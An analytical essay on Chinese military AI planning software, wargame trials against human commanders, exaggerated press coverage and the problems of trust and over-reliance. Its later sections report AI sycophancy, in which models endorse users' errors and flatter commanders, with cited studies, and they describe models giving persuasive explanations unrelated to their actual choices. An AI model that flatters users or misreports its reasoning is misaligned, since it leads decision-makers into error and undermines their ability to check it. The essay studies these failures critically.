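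A program can also start from past cases. It searches its records for a similar battle and adapts the plan that worked to the present terrain and forces. The difficulty is deciding which battles are similar. Two river crossings may involve the same number of tanks, but if the defenders had artillery in only one of them, that difference could matter far more. Wang Tong, Zhao Meijing and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame*, use a newer, related method. Their program keeps a memory of its games and reviews its losses. In one defeat, its vehicles rushed ahead of the infantry into an ambush. After several rounds of play, the vehicles followed the infantry and took fewer losses.

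Hierarchical planning breaks a mission into tasks small enough for one unit. *Task allocation in cooperative air combat based on multi-agent coalition* describes a program that divides a strike on several targets into subtasks, and then into pieces that a single aircraft can carry out. It then groups aircraft into coalitions. A coalition's value rises with the reward for its task and falls as it uses more capabilities and its members communicate more. A plan that needs less communication can therefore score higher than one with slightly better weapons, which would be useful under jamming.

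Splitting a mission into parts makes it much easier to compute, but the plans for the parts have to work together. At the river, the program might assign one company to hold a bridge and another to shell the road to it. Each plan may be sensible alone, but the shelling could leave the first company no way to retreat.

### Searching for better plans

Evolutionary methods start with a set of plans, score them, combine parts of the best ones, make a few random changes and repeat. Suppose six aircraft must attack three targets. One plan assigns the aircraft, in order, to targets 1-1-2-2-3-3, and another assigns them to 3-3-2-1-1-1. Joining the first half of the first plan to the second half of the other gives 1-1-2-1-1-1, which assigns no aircraft to target 3. The program has to repair such plans or score them badly enough to eliminate them.

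Yu, Ji and colleagues (2020) used a more elaborate version to assign targets in air combat. They evolved several cooperating populations of plans, allowed the plans to vary in length, and added operations that graft, split and splice them. They tested the method on calculated examples, including static and dynamic cases. Such tests can show that the program finds good assignments under their scoring system, but not that the scores reflect a real air battle.

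Such a program usually runs in one place with all the data. In *A Multi-Target Consensus-Based Auction Algorithm for Distributed Target Assignment*, engineers at Northwestern Polytechnical University object that centralized methods can be slow and unreliable, and propose an auction instead. In this kind of auction, each aircraft bids for the targets it could attack best and compares bids with its neighbours until they agree on who attacks what. The formation can then plan without a distant headquarters, though whoever wrote the bidding formula would still greatly influence the result.

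Tree search suits plans that unfold over several moves. The current situation is the trunk, each possible action is a branch, and each enemy reply is a smaller branch. If each side has ten options per move and makes three moves, there are a million possible sequences. Monte Carlo tree search plays out a sample of them and records the average result for each branch. It spends more of its later trials on branches that did well, but occasionally returns to neglected ones. It recommends the action that had the best results.

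In *Coordination Framework for Collaborative Disposal of Multi-intelligent Agents Based on Large Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues combined several levels of such trees with language-model agents to help commanders respond to sudden emergencies. Most of the team works at the North Automatic Control Technology Institute in Taiyuan, and one member is at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the CMC. They report much faster and more efficient responses than with traditional task allocation in several scenarios. The gain in speed is probably easier to establish than the gain in efficiency, which depends on what the simulation rewards.

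In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action) so that the total reward tends to rise. Engineers often describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, the program receives information about only part of the situation and chooses an action. The next situation depends on the current one and on that action.

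*A Hierarchical Cross-layer Closed-loop Learning Framework and Coordination Mechanism* applies this description at three levels. Individual machines learn to act on their own observations, a group learns how its members depend on each other, and a higher level revises the rules between tasks. What the machines learn goes up to the higher levels, and the revised rules come back down. In simulation, the full design outperformed the comparison models, including in scenarios that changed over time. But the paper is about how to evaluate intelligent equipment, which is quite different from drafting a campaign plan.

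Wang Tong's group says it turned to language models because learning methods are unstable and need too much computing power for large wargames, while rules take a lot of work to write and generalize badly.

### Language models as planners

A language model already contains general knowledge about tanks, roads and ambushes, so engineers can describe a situation in words and ask for a plan without training a new model. *Self Generated Wargame AI* (2023) is an early example. Each unit's agent describes its next move in a sentence, such as preparing to capture a control point by road, and a language model converts the sentence into game moves. The agents coordinate by exchanging these sentences, which people can also read.

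Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Planning and Processing Framework for Complex Tasks*, describe AutoPlan, a program that separates planning from execution. It breaks a complicated instruction into a sequence of basic tasks, then carries them out one by one, using outside tools where necessary. This design suits a language model, which can use a calculator for march times instead of estimating them. The group tested AutoPlan on its own set of tasks from a military game. Wang Fei-Yue, whose work on parallel systems cites Qian Xuesen, co-authored the paper.

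Kania cites two other papers from 2024 that deal more directly with command. Li Xiaodong, Liu Xiaoyi and Wang Xinpeng, at a PLA laboratory for information systems engineering, discussed command-and-control agents based on "chain of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Their work is a proposal, which they called an "application conception". Sun Yi and colleagues described a command process with several language-model agents in nested loops. The team came from PLA research institutes, the Army Engineering University and the National Defense University's Joint Operations College.

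Nesting could let software replan at different speeds. At the river, an inner loop could reroute a company around a broken bridge in seconds, while an outer loop reassessed every ten minutes whether the reserve should go south at all. The design needs a way to stop the inner loop when the outer one changes the plan, or the software could keep routing units to the wrong battle.

Wang Tong's group published clearer results in 2025. Its program plans for teams first and then for the units in each team, and the teams exchange information. Without that exchange, one team's only remaining vehicle tried to seize a point while two nearby teams did nothing. With the exchange, a neighbouring team came to help.

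On a fixed map, the program won 81.0 per cent of its games against three other programs, compared with 63.0 per cent for an existing agent that faced the same opponents. It also won between 76 and 80 per cent on three other maps, where the best alternative on each won between 58 and 62 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that it can adapt to new terrain. Removing the exchange between teams lowered the fixed-map win rate to 74.4 per cent, and removing the memory lowered it to 78.0 per cent.

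The memory result is weak. Every win rate against an individual opponent on the fixed map is an even number, which suggests 50 games per pairing and 300 in total. A difference of three percentage points would then be nine games, which could easily be luck. The side a program played also mattered. Wang Tong's program won 90.7 per cent as blue but 71.3 per cent as red, a bigger gap than the one between the program and the existing agent.

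*WGSR-Bench* (2025) is more pessimistic about a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Its wargame agent works from an objective through planning to execution, using hand-written rules for the planning. The researchers still judged language models to be at an early stage in strategic reasoning. Both findings can be true, because a program can beat other programs without reasoning well about an opponent's strategy. Both studies tested models that are now well over a year old, so current models would probably do better.

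Several teams have moved from tanks to boats. *A decision architecture for unmanned surface vessel swarms using large language models and prompt engineering* describes a program based on Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese language model. One component detects ships in images, another describes the situation in words, and the language model chooses actions that a conventional controller turns into steering and speed commands. In simulation, four boats trapped a single opponent 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a traditional rule-based method. In battles between ten boats a side, the success rate rose from 25 to 75 per cent. The improvement is large, but the rule-based method was a weak baseline, since it failed in most trials even with four boats against one.

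*A real-time decision-making method for USV swarm area coverage* covers a simpler mission, patrolling around islands. The program translates spoken-style orders into routes that don't conflict, and revises them when something goes wrong. It succeeded in over 80 per cent of long, complex tasks on average and handled over 70 per cent of unexpected events. The researchers compared different language models. The results are promising for a laboratory, but a navy would still need to know what the boats did when the program failed.

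A Chinese program called COA-LLM deals more directly with courses of action. Zou, Ding and colleagues, some of whom work at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Chengdu, describe it in *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*. It converts the situation into text, gives the text to general models such as GPT and DeepSeek, and translates their answers into commands. Older assignment methods choose from a list of tasks, while COA-LLM can also choose positions in continuous space. The team compared it in simulation with optimization and machine-learning methods and concluded that it was feasible and effective.

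The name resembles that of COA-GPT, an American program in which a language model uses excerpts from US military doctrine to draft plans within seconds, and a commander can ask for changes before approving one (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). American army researchers also had to use a game as a substitute for war, testing the program in a militarized version of the video game StarCraft II.

Liu Dayong's group studied ways to combine language models with behaviour trees, finite state machines, heuristic search and reinforcement learning, and expects such combinations to give the best results. This seems sensible, because a language model could propose a flank attack that no rule-writer had thought of, and a search program could then check whether the fuel would last.

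Some other military language models do less than their descriptions suggest. The engineering university of the People's Armed Police developed a system called Aiwu, which Cui, Gao and colleagues, in *“Aiwu Large Model+”*, connect with task planning and decision support. However, they set out to verify only its advantages in handling several kinds of input and understanding military terms. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, include a sample question about the steps a commander takes to reach a decision. Their model lists analysing the enemy, judging the situation and drafting combat plans, but listing these steps does not show that it can draft a plan.

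### Why a high score may not mean a good plan

Simulators leave things out, and planning programs tend to favor plans that benefit from the omissions. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true score of 5, but the simulator's estimates are typically off by about one point, at random. The highest estimate will be around 8.2. The software picks that plan because the simulator overrated it, and the overestimate tends to grow as the software searches more plans. A staff could reduce the problem by rerunning the leading plans in a different simulator, but only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

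The enemy in a test often behaves in a fixed way. The three opponents in Wang Tong's test were programs whose designers had decided before the match how they would learn or respond. An agent can beat such a program by finding one pattern it repeats. But a human enemy who noticed that the PLA's software kept recommending the main road would start blocking that road.

Objectives are also hard to score. Suppose one plan destroys eight targets and loses two aircraft, while another destroys six and loses one. If each target earns 1 point and each lost aircraft subtracts 1, the first plan wins by 6 to 5. If each lost aircraft subtracts 3, the second wins by 3 to 2. Officers can at least argue about how many points to deduct for an aircraft. It is much harder to put a number on frightening a neutral country or leaving the enemy a way to stop fighting, so an engineer may leave such effects out, which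 gives them a value of zero in the software's comparison.

Finally, a program can produce in seconds a plan that takes an hour to understand. An evolutionary search might report that an assignment scored 7.3 without giving a reason an officer could question. Language models seem to do better, and Wang Tong's group presents its program's written reasoning about tasks and cooperation as an advantage. But a model can write a persuasive reason that had little effect on its choice. One way to test the reason is to change a fact it cites. If the software recommends Plan A because the road is open, and still recommends it after someone enters that the road is blocked, the explanation didn't help the officer understand the choice.

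### The strike planner reported in August 2026

In August 2026 the press reported that PLA software had planned coordinated air strikes by more than 100 tactical units. Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) cited the South China Morning Post, and Global Times' *Official documentary reveals PLA Air Force intelligent strike-planning system* cited CCTV, the state broadcaster. The reports trace back to a television documentary that aired on 2 August, not to a technical paper. China Military Online, the PLA's website, listed the system's live-fire test among the episode's highlights and described the series as a film that explains political thought.

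*智能系统让规模打击分秒不差* (CCTV News, 2026) describes software for planning strikes in air force exercises with hundreds of targets and dozens of formations, too many for traditional calculation. A team under Deng Jianping, who had spent 20 years testing missiles, built the software. The hardest part was understanding the logic of the battle, from choosing targets and weapons to getting through defences and assessing damage. Fifteen days before the exercise, the core module failed its first virtual test and the requirements doubled. CCTV reports that the strikes were nevertheless on time to the second.

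The failed test makes the story more believable, although films of this kind routinely show a crisis overcome by sleepless effort. The rest of the account is hard to assess. Global Times reports that missiles and bombs hit their designated targets in the live test, but that result depended partly on the weapons themselves. The precise timing shows that the software could produce a workable schedule, but not that the targets were the right ones or that a human staff would have done worse.

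In *Chiny przyspieszyły najtrudniejszą część wojny*, Łysoń (2026) points out that nobody has published how fast the system plans, how often people correct it, or how it copes with enemy deception. It's also unclear whether it uses machine learning, classical optimization, rules or simulation. CCTV describes it matching many formations to many targets in waves, which is close to the assignment problem that Yu's and Liu Pan's groups tackled with evolutionary and swarm methods. The air force could have built a very useful planner without a language model or anything else most people now call AI.

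That would also reconcile the documentary with a much less favorable Chinese assessment. Segye Ilbo's *中 연구진 “중국 군사용 AI, 외국에 비해 성능 크게 떨어져”* relays a South China Morning Post report on a July 2026 article by researchers from the People's Armed Police, including its engineering university. They wrote that Chinese military AI models mainly answer questions and generate content, and lag well behind foreign language models. Their assessment carries some weight because the engineering university built Aiwu.

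A published paper helps verify a claim only if someone reads it carefully. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, one of the companies named, fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology checked the Chinese paper behind the report and argued, in *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, that the paper described no military AI and no experiment with Baidu's model.

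## Wargames and simulation trials: machines against human commanders

Chinese institutes have tested their planning programs against people as well as other programs, because one that beats other programs may still lose to an officer. They mostly use wargames, in which two sides move units on a map and fixed rules determine what each unit can see and which shots hit. *From Chess to Warfighting* (謝, 2021), a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, argues that AI has to be proven in computer wargames before it can contribute to military decisions.

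### AlphaGo and the PLA

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. One kind of neural network proposed its moves and another estimated who was winning. The program learned first from games between human experts and then by playing against itself.

PLA researchers reacted quickly to the AlphaGo match. Within three weeks, the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions. In July it published "Military Command Facing New Challenges in the Era of Intelligentization", by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, cites this article as part of a wider PLA debate about AI and the future of command. Kania also reports high-level seminars, and remarks that the PLA was learning from a game this time, rather than from other countries'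 wars as it usually does.

According to Kania, PLA strategists saw AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol as proof that AI could do the kind of complex analysis that war requires, perhaps better than people. Some expected fighting to become so fast that keeping a human in the loop would be a liability. The match is poor evidence for that expectation, because both players had two hours of thinking time and AlphaGo won by finding better moves within the same limit.

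### Why a wargame is harder than Go

*Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares Go, which has about 10³⁶⁰ possible states, with two-player poker, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. Go players can see the whole board, so they always know exactly which state the game is in. A poker player can't see the other hand, so what the player does see is consistent with about a thousand different situations on average.

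Wargame players also can't see everything. If three different enemy companies are hidden among 20 woods, with no more than one in each, there are 6,840 possible arrangements, and a plan that works well against one may be disastrous against another. The program has to work out which arrangements are likely from what a sensible opponent would have done, and the opponent may be bluffing.

Dice make it harder for a program to learn from its results. In a typical Chinese wargame, the software looks up the strength of an attack and then adjusts the result with two dice, so the same shot might destroy a squad or do nothing. If a shot needs a nine or more to destroy a tank, it succeeds only 28 per cent of the time. A program that misses this shot twice could wrongly rate a good move as bad. Mistakes are also hard to recover from because lost units never come back, whereas a player of the video game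 StarCraft can build new ones.

The two sides are also usually unequal. In many scenarios red has the weaker force but better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks. AlphaGo improved by playing itself, which works well when both sides have a fair chance. A program playing the weaker side may lose so often that it learns little about which of its moves were good. Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had solved the problems of unequal sides and dice in wargames.

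### Prophet, Xiao Yi and War Skull

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation built the first well-known Chinese program for playing wargames, CASIA-Prophet 1.0 (先知). In September 2017 the program played human teams at a forum at the PLA National Defense University's Joint Operations College. It won seven games to one with no human help, according to China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting*, and in December it beat top teams three to one. In April 2018 Xiao Yi, an "AI commander program", beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two at a competition run by a state rocket academy.

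These matches are short, so a program no better than its opponents could do well by chance. It would win at least seven games out of eight 3.5 per cent of the time, at least six out of eight 14 per cent of the time, and at least three out of four 31 per cent of the time. Prophet's seven-to-one result in September is therefore fairly good evidence that it was better than those teams at that game, and the other two results are much weaker evidence. These percentages assume that the games were independent and the sides were fair. If Prophet had the stronger force in most of the September games, that result would be weaker evidence too.

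The significance of Prophet's results also depends on whom it beat. 張 writes that it defeated a team of senior staff officers, while China Brief mentions only human teams. Many civilian universities have taken part in the national wargame contests, and beating a good student player is a different test from beating an experienced officer.

The programs may not have been very creative, either. Yin and colleagues report that most contest programs since 2017 have used rules that engineers wrote from the experience of strong human players. Such a program can usefully apply good human tactics quickly and without tiring, but this falls well short of discovering new moves, as AlphaGo did. The programs that learned for themselves often did so in tiny battles, such as an evenly matched fight between tanks.

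In 2020 the institute's newer program, AlphaWar, which combined learning from examples with self-play, passed a "Turing test" in matches against professional-level players. A Turing test normally measures whether people can tell a machine from a person, so this result suggests a humanlike style more than a high standard of play. Yin's group says that some programs had reached a professional level in particular scenarios. But in a paper submitted in 2021, almost four years after Prophet's victory, the group concluded that current algorithms were still some way from a breakthrough against people in wargames. The group had an incentive to present its own institute's win as that breakthrough, so this is probably the most reliable judgment of the early contests.

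The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built a separate series of programs called War Skull (战颅). According to 張, they combine stored knowledge with several kinds of machine learning, and were trained on games between people and on the program's games against itself. At the national contest in 2020, War Skull II had to protect a fleet from a stronger air force that was trying to overwhelm its defences. Without human instructions, it coordinated the ships' air defences with its few remaining aircraft and used decoys to make the enemy waste ammunition.

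The plan is sensible, and fairly sophisticated if the program found it unaided. But 張 gives neither the opponent nor the score, and one good episode could easily be the best of many. Kania says that War Skull has reportedly moved toward operational use. 張 says it took part in the PLA's Joint Sword-2024 exercise around Taiwan, but his source is an opinion column.

### The virtual commander

Jia Chenxing's team at the Joint Operations College designed a program to behave like a particular kind of general, whereas contest programs are designed to win. The team made this "virtual commander" public in May 2024. The journalist Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that it imitates a human commander's experience, ways of thinking, personality and even flaws.

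A program that imitates a general can make the opposite decision from one built to win. Suppose a cautious general held back the reserve in eight out of ten exercises when the enemy's intentions were unclear. In the same situation, a program built to win would send the reserve whenever the simulation favoured it, while a faithful imitation would hold it back about eight times in ten, even if that lost some battles. The imitation is useful for training staff who will work with such a general, or for predicting how a campaign would go under one, but this does not make it a good adviser.

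In large computer wargames involving all the PLA's services, the virtual commander has supreme authority over the simulated forces. It has no authority over real forces, and the team keeps it in the laboratory. Chen attributes this restriction to the principle that the party commands the gun, under which only the CMC can mobilise the PLA.

The principle clearly rules out a program that commands troops, but not one that advises a general. There may be more practical reasons for the confinement. A headquarters has little use for software that reproduces its commander's flaws, and an enemy who stole an accurate imitation could use it to practise beating PLA generals.

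### The battalion agent of March 2026

On 12 March 2026 a team led by Bo Huang of NUDT published a paper in Command Control and Simulation on an AI agent for battalion headquarters. The same journal had earlier published the virtual commander paper. Most foreign coverage follows a South China Morning Post story, which called the agent something like a digital chief of staff.

The agent mainly identifies "critical information requirements", the unanswered questions that matter most to the mission. It combines a language model, which interprets incoming reports, with a constantly updated battlefield map, and checks its suggestions against military doctrine. At the river, it might advise the commander to find out first whether the armoured column has bridging equipment. This is a more modest task than drafting a whole plan, and probably a better use of a language model.

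The researchers tested the agent in a simulated amphibious landing, with troops and armour pushing inland from a beachhead. The agent detected an enemy armoured battalion moving. It compared the reports with doctrine, found that nobody had located the enemy's reserves, and treated this as a sign of a possible ambush. Within seconds, it had prioritised finding the reserves.

The Romanian outlet Digi24 reports that the agent then recommended sending reconnaissance units, while the Peruvian outlet La República, in *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate*, reports that it assigned them. The second account would mean that the agent commanded troops in the simulation rather than advising a commander. "Recommended" seems more likely, since the team designed the agent to support a commander.

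Spotting the missing reserves is impressive because people easily overlook what isn't in a report. If doctrine says that an armoured force keeps a reserve, though, a simple checklist could also have flagged that no report mentioned one. The example would be stronger evidence for the language model if the gap were one that no rule-writer had foreseen.

The researchers compared the agent with five military experts who had an average of 12 years' service and research experience in amphibious warfare. The best-known result is that the agent improved the observe-orient-decide-act loop by 43 per cent. Digi24 reports that the command team acted 43 per cent faster than before, which is ambiguous. A loop that used to take 15 minutes would take about eight and a half if it became 43 per cent shorter, but about ten and a half if the team worked at 1.43 times the speed. "Than before" also suggests a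 comparison between a team with the agent and the same team without it, rather than between the agent and the experts.

With communications disrupted, the agent recalled key information with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and La República reports that it did better than both the human operators and conventional software. This is a useful result for a force that expects jamming. Still, an agent that scored 90 per cent on 50 key facts would miss five, which could include the location of the enemy's reserves. A commander would also want to know how many unimportant questions the agent raised, because software can avoid missing anything by flagging everything.

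The researchers acknowledge a "cold start" problem. The agent relies on a record of the commander's earlier decisions, so it has no baseline for someone new. It would therefore give the least help to newly appointed battalion commanders, who probably need it most. This is a problem for the PLA, which worries about commanders who can't judge a situation on their own. The team could use the average habits of other commanders as a baseline, but then the agent would prompt the newcomer to think like everyone else.

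The agent also depends heavily on historical data, which makes unprecedented situations difficult for it to handle. The team has not yet adapted it to cities or mountains. They plan to coordinate several agents, use blockchain-like technology to make the system more resilient, and produce a version for smaller units.

### From "embedded" to "deployed"

Press coverage can exaggerate a research result, as in CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The headline says "deploys", but the article says that the researchers have embedded the agent in a command information platform capable of supporting battalion operations. Digi24 says the PLA has reportedly integrated it into its battalion command structures, and La República says both that China is testing it and that it already works inside command platforms.

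Engineers can embed an agent in a platform entirely in a laboratory if they have a copy of the command software, a way for the agent to read its data and a place on the screen for the agent's advice. This is real progress, because many research programs only work with data that their makers have prepared by hand. Deployment would require a battalion with the software, officers trained on it and someone to repair it, and none of the three outlets names such a battalion.

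CW Pakistan also says the researchers suggested that this might be the first autonomous command tool in frontline operations. If that report is accurate, some of the exaggeration came from the researchers. But a trial against five experts in a simulated landing is the kind of test a team runs on a prototype, so "embedded in a platform" is the safest description.

### How three prompts became "military AI"

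A paper in the same journal had led to a worse misunderstanding in January 2024, when a news story about it sent Baidu's shares down. The South China Morning Post reported that a military AI had turned sensor data and frontline reports into words or images, sent them to Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark, and questioned both models with no human involvement. Pekingnology found only three prompts and three answers in the Chinese paper.

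The researchers, from a PLA information engineering university, first gave Ernie a list of the American and Libyan forces from the 1986 US air raid on Libya. They asked it to plan the American attack in two phases, one to destroy Libya's air defences and another to overwhelm the main targets. Ernie produced a plan with those two phases. The newspaper reported that the models had predicted the next American move, and it dated the conflict to 2011 rather than 1986.

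Next they asked how Libya should respond. Ernie made the obvious suggestion of concentrating air defences around cities such as Tripoli and Benghazi. It also suggested cooperating with countries such as Russia, although in 1986 that would have been the Soviet Union. Finally they gave Spark a map of the 1991 Gulf War and asked what several of the armies would do. The newspaper said the military AI had created this map, but Pekingnology found identical maps in public sources.

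Pekingnology adds that both wars were well known, so the models could have reproduced what happened from their training data instead of predicting it. The researchers were more cautious than the newspaper. They found Ernie's forecasts too general and called their work a preliminary idea.

The paper contributed to the confusion by calling the prompts "experiments" and describing a future agent that would work out the results of battles "fully automatically" (全自动), which a hurried reader could mistake for an existing system. The newspaper also wrote at first that the laboratory had established a "physical link" with the commercial models. It later changed this to say that the laboratory had tested its AI on them, but didn't flag the change until Monday evening, after Baidu had lost about HK$36 billion of its market value in a day.

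Pekingnology overcorrects slightly when its subtitle says there was no experiment with Ernie or Spark "and thus no link with PLA", since PLA researchers did type prompts into both models and publish the answers. It also once mistranslates "LLM" as "Long Short-Term Memory", an older kind of neural network. These errors don't affect its main finding, which readers can check against the Chinese passages it prints beside its translations.

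### Faster at what?

Speed is the easiest thing to measure in these trials. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed to have assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, an average of less than five milliseconds each. Unless the researchers used many computers in parallel, each assessment was probably a quick calculation rather than careful reasoning.

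Ten thousand scenarios can also differ in only a few ways. Four variables, such as the weather, the number of tanks, their speed and the state of the road, produce 10,000 combinations if each has ten possible values. If none of the variables covers whether the column at the river is a feint, the software can assess every combination and still leave out the most important question. To show that the number of scenarios helped, the researchers would have to find that the plan chosen after 10,000 won more often than the one chosen after 100.

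The value of a faster decision depends on the deadline. Suppose a staff takes 14 minutes without an agent and chooses the right plan 80 per cent of the time, but with the agent takes eight minutes and is right only 70 per cent of the time. The agent helps if the enemy arrives in ten minutes, because the slower decision would come too late, but the staff would do better without it if the enemy arrives in 20. Readers can't judge whether the agent helps from a 43 per cent cut in decision time unless the researchers also report how good the decisions were.

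The NUDT trial is limited more by its single scenario than by its small sample of five experts. A large, consistent advantage can show up even in a small group. If each comparison were a coin toss, the agent would have only a one in 32 chance of beating all five experts. But testing them all on the same landing provides very little evidence about other operations, such as a river crossing, however much it shows about that landing.

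Another concern is that the designers controlled the test. A team that writes the scenario knows where the ambush is. If it also uses the same doctrine to guide the agent and to decide which information was critical, a score of 90 per cent partly measures how closely the agent follows that doctrine. The experts may have had good reasons for asking different questions.

A more convincing trial would use several unfamiliar scenarios, give the agent to a randomly chosen half of the staffs, and let the opposing team study the agent beforehand. Officers who didn't know which staffs had used it would judge the decisions, and the researchers would then simulate each decision many times so that luck didn't make a bad plan look good. Staffs would also swap sides, since one side usually has the better force.

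It would help if someone other than the agent's developers ran the trial. *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), a standard from CICC, the Chinese professional society that has sponsored many of the contests, might make this easier. If institutes build their wargames to a common design, one institute can run another's program without rewriting it, though they would still have to be willing to let rivals try to beat their programs.

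## Expert writing on trust, explanation and over-reliance

Even if a program beat officers in a fair test, staff would still need to know when to trust it. Chinese experts were writing about this problem before language models became popular. Bresnick's 2024 review for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a useful record of their views at the time.

He searched the main Chinese database of academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant articles in full and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of those, defence industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

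His search terms did not include "command" or "decision", so a paper on staff software entered the sample only if its abstract used one of the terms he did search for. The sample therefore probably leans toward people who think about weapons going wrong and wars escalating.

Chinese experts named obstacles in seven areas: trustworthy AI, data, network security, sensors, communications, technical standards, and testing. Besides the shortage of combat data, researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military records were still on paper. Others wrote that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every scenario it might face, that the tests are expensive and sometimes unsafe, and that a system's intelligence is hard to measure. Poor testing makes the software harder to trust because officers can't look up how often it has been wrong.

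Bresnick lists 20 complaints about trust, and eight are about AI that can't explain its answers. He chose these as examples, so they don't show what share of authors held each view. The authors also worried about unpredictable systems, inputs designed to fool a neural network, and people relying on AI too much. Most still seemed to favour building the systems.

Bresnick does not claim that these authors influenced the PLA or knew its latest technology. His sample ends a month after ChatGPT's release, and some of the complaints are now out of date, such as the one that AI struggles with abstract concepts. In the 2023 PLA Daily articles that Takagi surveyed, some authors warned that ChatGPT could not recognise its own errors or update itself in real time, and that it gave random answers on military subjects outside its training data.

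According to Colville in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, researchers from an unnamed department of the CMC's Joint Staff wrote in August 2025 of a "trust crisis" caused by the algorithmic black box. They also complained of inertia in a traditional military system that resists AI. Colville cautions that an article the PLA allows foreigners to read could be signalling or misdirection. However, a complaint about the military's own inertia would be unlikely to impress an enemy.

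### One recommendation under time pressure

A staff can go wrong about trust in at least four ways, though these authors tend to discuss it as one problem. At the river, the staff has 15 minutes to decide when the software rates the column 92 per cent likely to be the main attack and recommends sending the whole reserve south. The column is a feint. The software was trained on exercises in which every column with artillery behind it went on to attack, so its estimate is far too high, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from a reliable one.

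Two minutes later, an intelligence officer asks for the reason. An older neural network can only output the score again. A language model might generate an explanation that the column's speed and artillery fit an attack. That is true, but they fit a feint just as well. Neither output shows that the software gave no weight to the missing bridging equipment. The officer has to go back through the drone video, which will take another 12 minutes.

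Meanwhile the operations officer trusts the software too little. The officer remembers a false alarm last week and wants to ignore the software and assess everything by hand. Ignoring it would do no harm today, but if the column were the main attack, a 20-minute manual assessment would delay the reserve too long.

With two minutes left, the software's recommendation has a high score, the intelligence officer hasn't finished checking it, and one of the commander's colleagues resents the software. The commander accepts the recommendation, an example of automation bias that the earlier failures made more likely. If the software had given a useful reason at the start, the intelligence officer might have finished the check in time.

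More trust in AI would have helped the operations officer and hurt the commander, so the PLA can't solve this by persuading everyone to trust it more or everyone to trust it less. Human review helps only when it removes more errors than it adds. Suppose a headquarters makes 100 decisions like this one, each with two options. The software recommends the right option 80 times, and the staff working alone would choose it 65 times. If the staff check each recommendation, catch 10 of the 20 mistakes and wrongly reject five good recommendations, they get 85 decisions right. If they wrongly reject 15 instead, they get only 75 right, and would have done better to accept every recommendation.

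### Cocoons and flattery

In 2022 the PLA Daily warned of a "cocoon" effect, in which algorithms narrow what a commander sees. Shopping and video apps do something similar to their users. If a commander keeps opening reports about the south, software that ranks reports by apparent interest will put more of them at the top, and soon the screen will show almost nothing about the north. The commander may still feel very well informed, and every report on the screen may be accurate.

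American authors share this concern. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises an argument by Elise Annett and James Giordano that military AI determines "which data are viable and valuable" before it presents options. Even a commander who makes the final decision can therefore lose much of the choice to the AI beforehand.

A PLA Daily author warned on 9 June 2026 that sycophantic AI models can endorse blatant errors to suit their users, creating "information cocoons" and validating choices the user has already made (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). The author blamed the way developers train models, including their use of human feedback. If the people rating answers prefer the ones that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

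*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) divides sycophancy into three types, according to whether the model goes along with a user's facts, judgments or feelings. At the river, a model might accept the commander's mistaken claim that a drone saw bridging equipment. It might get the facts right but endorse the commander's conclusion that this is the main attack. Or it might praise the commander's instincts. The staff can check a false fact against the video, but an over-generous judgment is harder to catch because the evidence is ambiguous.

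An information cocoon usually builds up as someone uses the software, while a model can flatter a user on the first question, especially a leading one such as "Confirm that this is the main attack." The two problems also reinforce each other. A model that has received only reports from the south can agree with a commander who expects the main attack there, and cite plenty of evidence.

AI's tendency to side with its users is well documented outside the military. *AI Sycophancy*, from HKU Business School in Hong Kong, cites tests in which AI defended users about 51 per cent of the time across nearly 2,000 types of behaviour that people generally consider wrong. In follow-up experiments, users who received the AI's approval became more convinced that they had been right. These were civilians dealing with personal matters, so the figures don't transfer to a military headquarters. The second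 finding is still worrying because it suggests that a flattering adviser makes people more certain, and so less likely to check whether they are right.

### Why rank makes this worse

An information cocoon can form at several levels of a steep hierarchy. Suppose 1,000 reports come in from the front, and software at each of three headquarters passes up the fifth it ranks as most relevant. The first sends up 200, the second 40 and the third 8. If all three headquarters use the same model, or have learned that their superiors care about the south, the eight reports will probably agree. Commanders at the top may never learn that the north is quiet, because units don't report that nothing happened.

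Rank also makes a model's tendency to agree with its user more dangerous. If a general says the column is the main attack and the model agrees, the staff seems to have two opinions in favour, but it has only one if the model is repeating the general's view. A major who disagrees must now contradict both a superior and a computer. Someone in a less hierarchical staff might be more willing to suggest the opposite to the model and see if it agrees with that too.

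Officers also have an incentive to follow the software, because they can point to its recommendation if it turns out to be wrong, whereas wrongly overruling it is a personal mistake. After the purges, following it may look much safer, so this kind of automation bias can occur even among officers who don't trust the machine.

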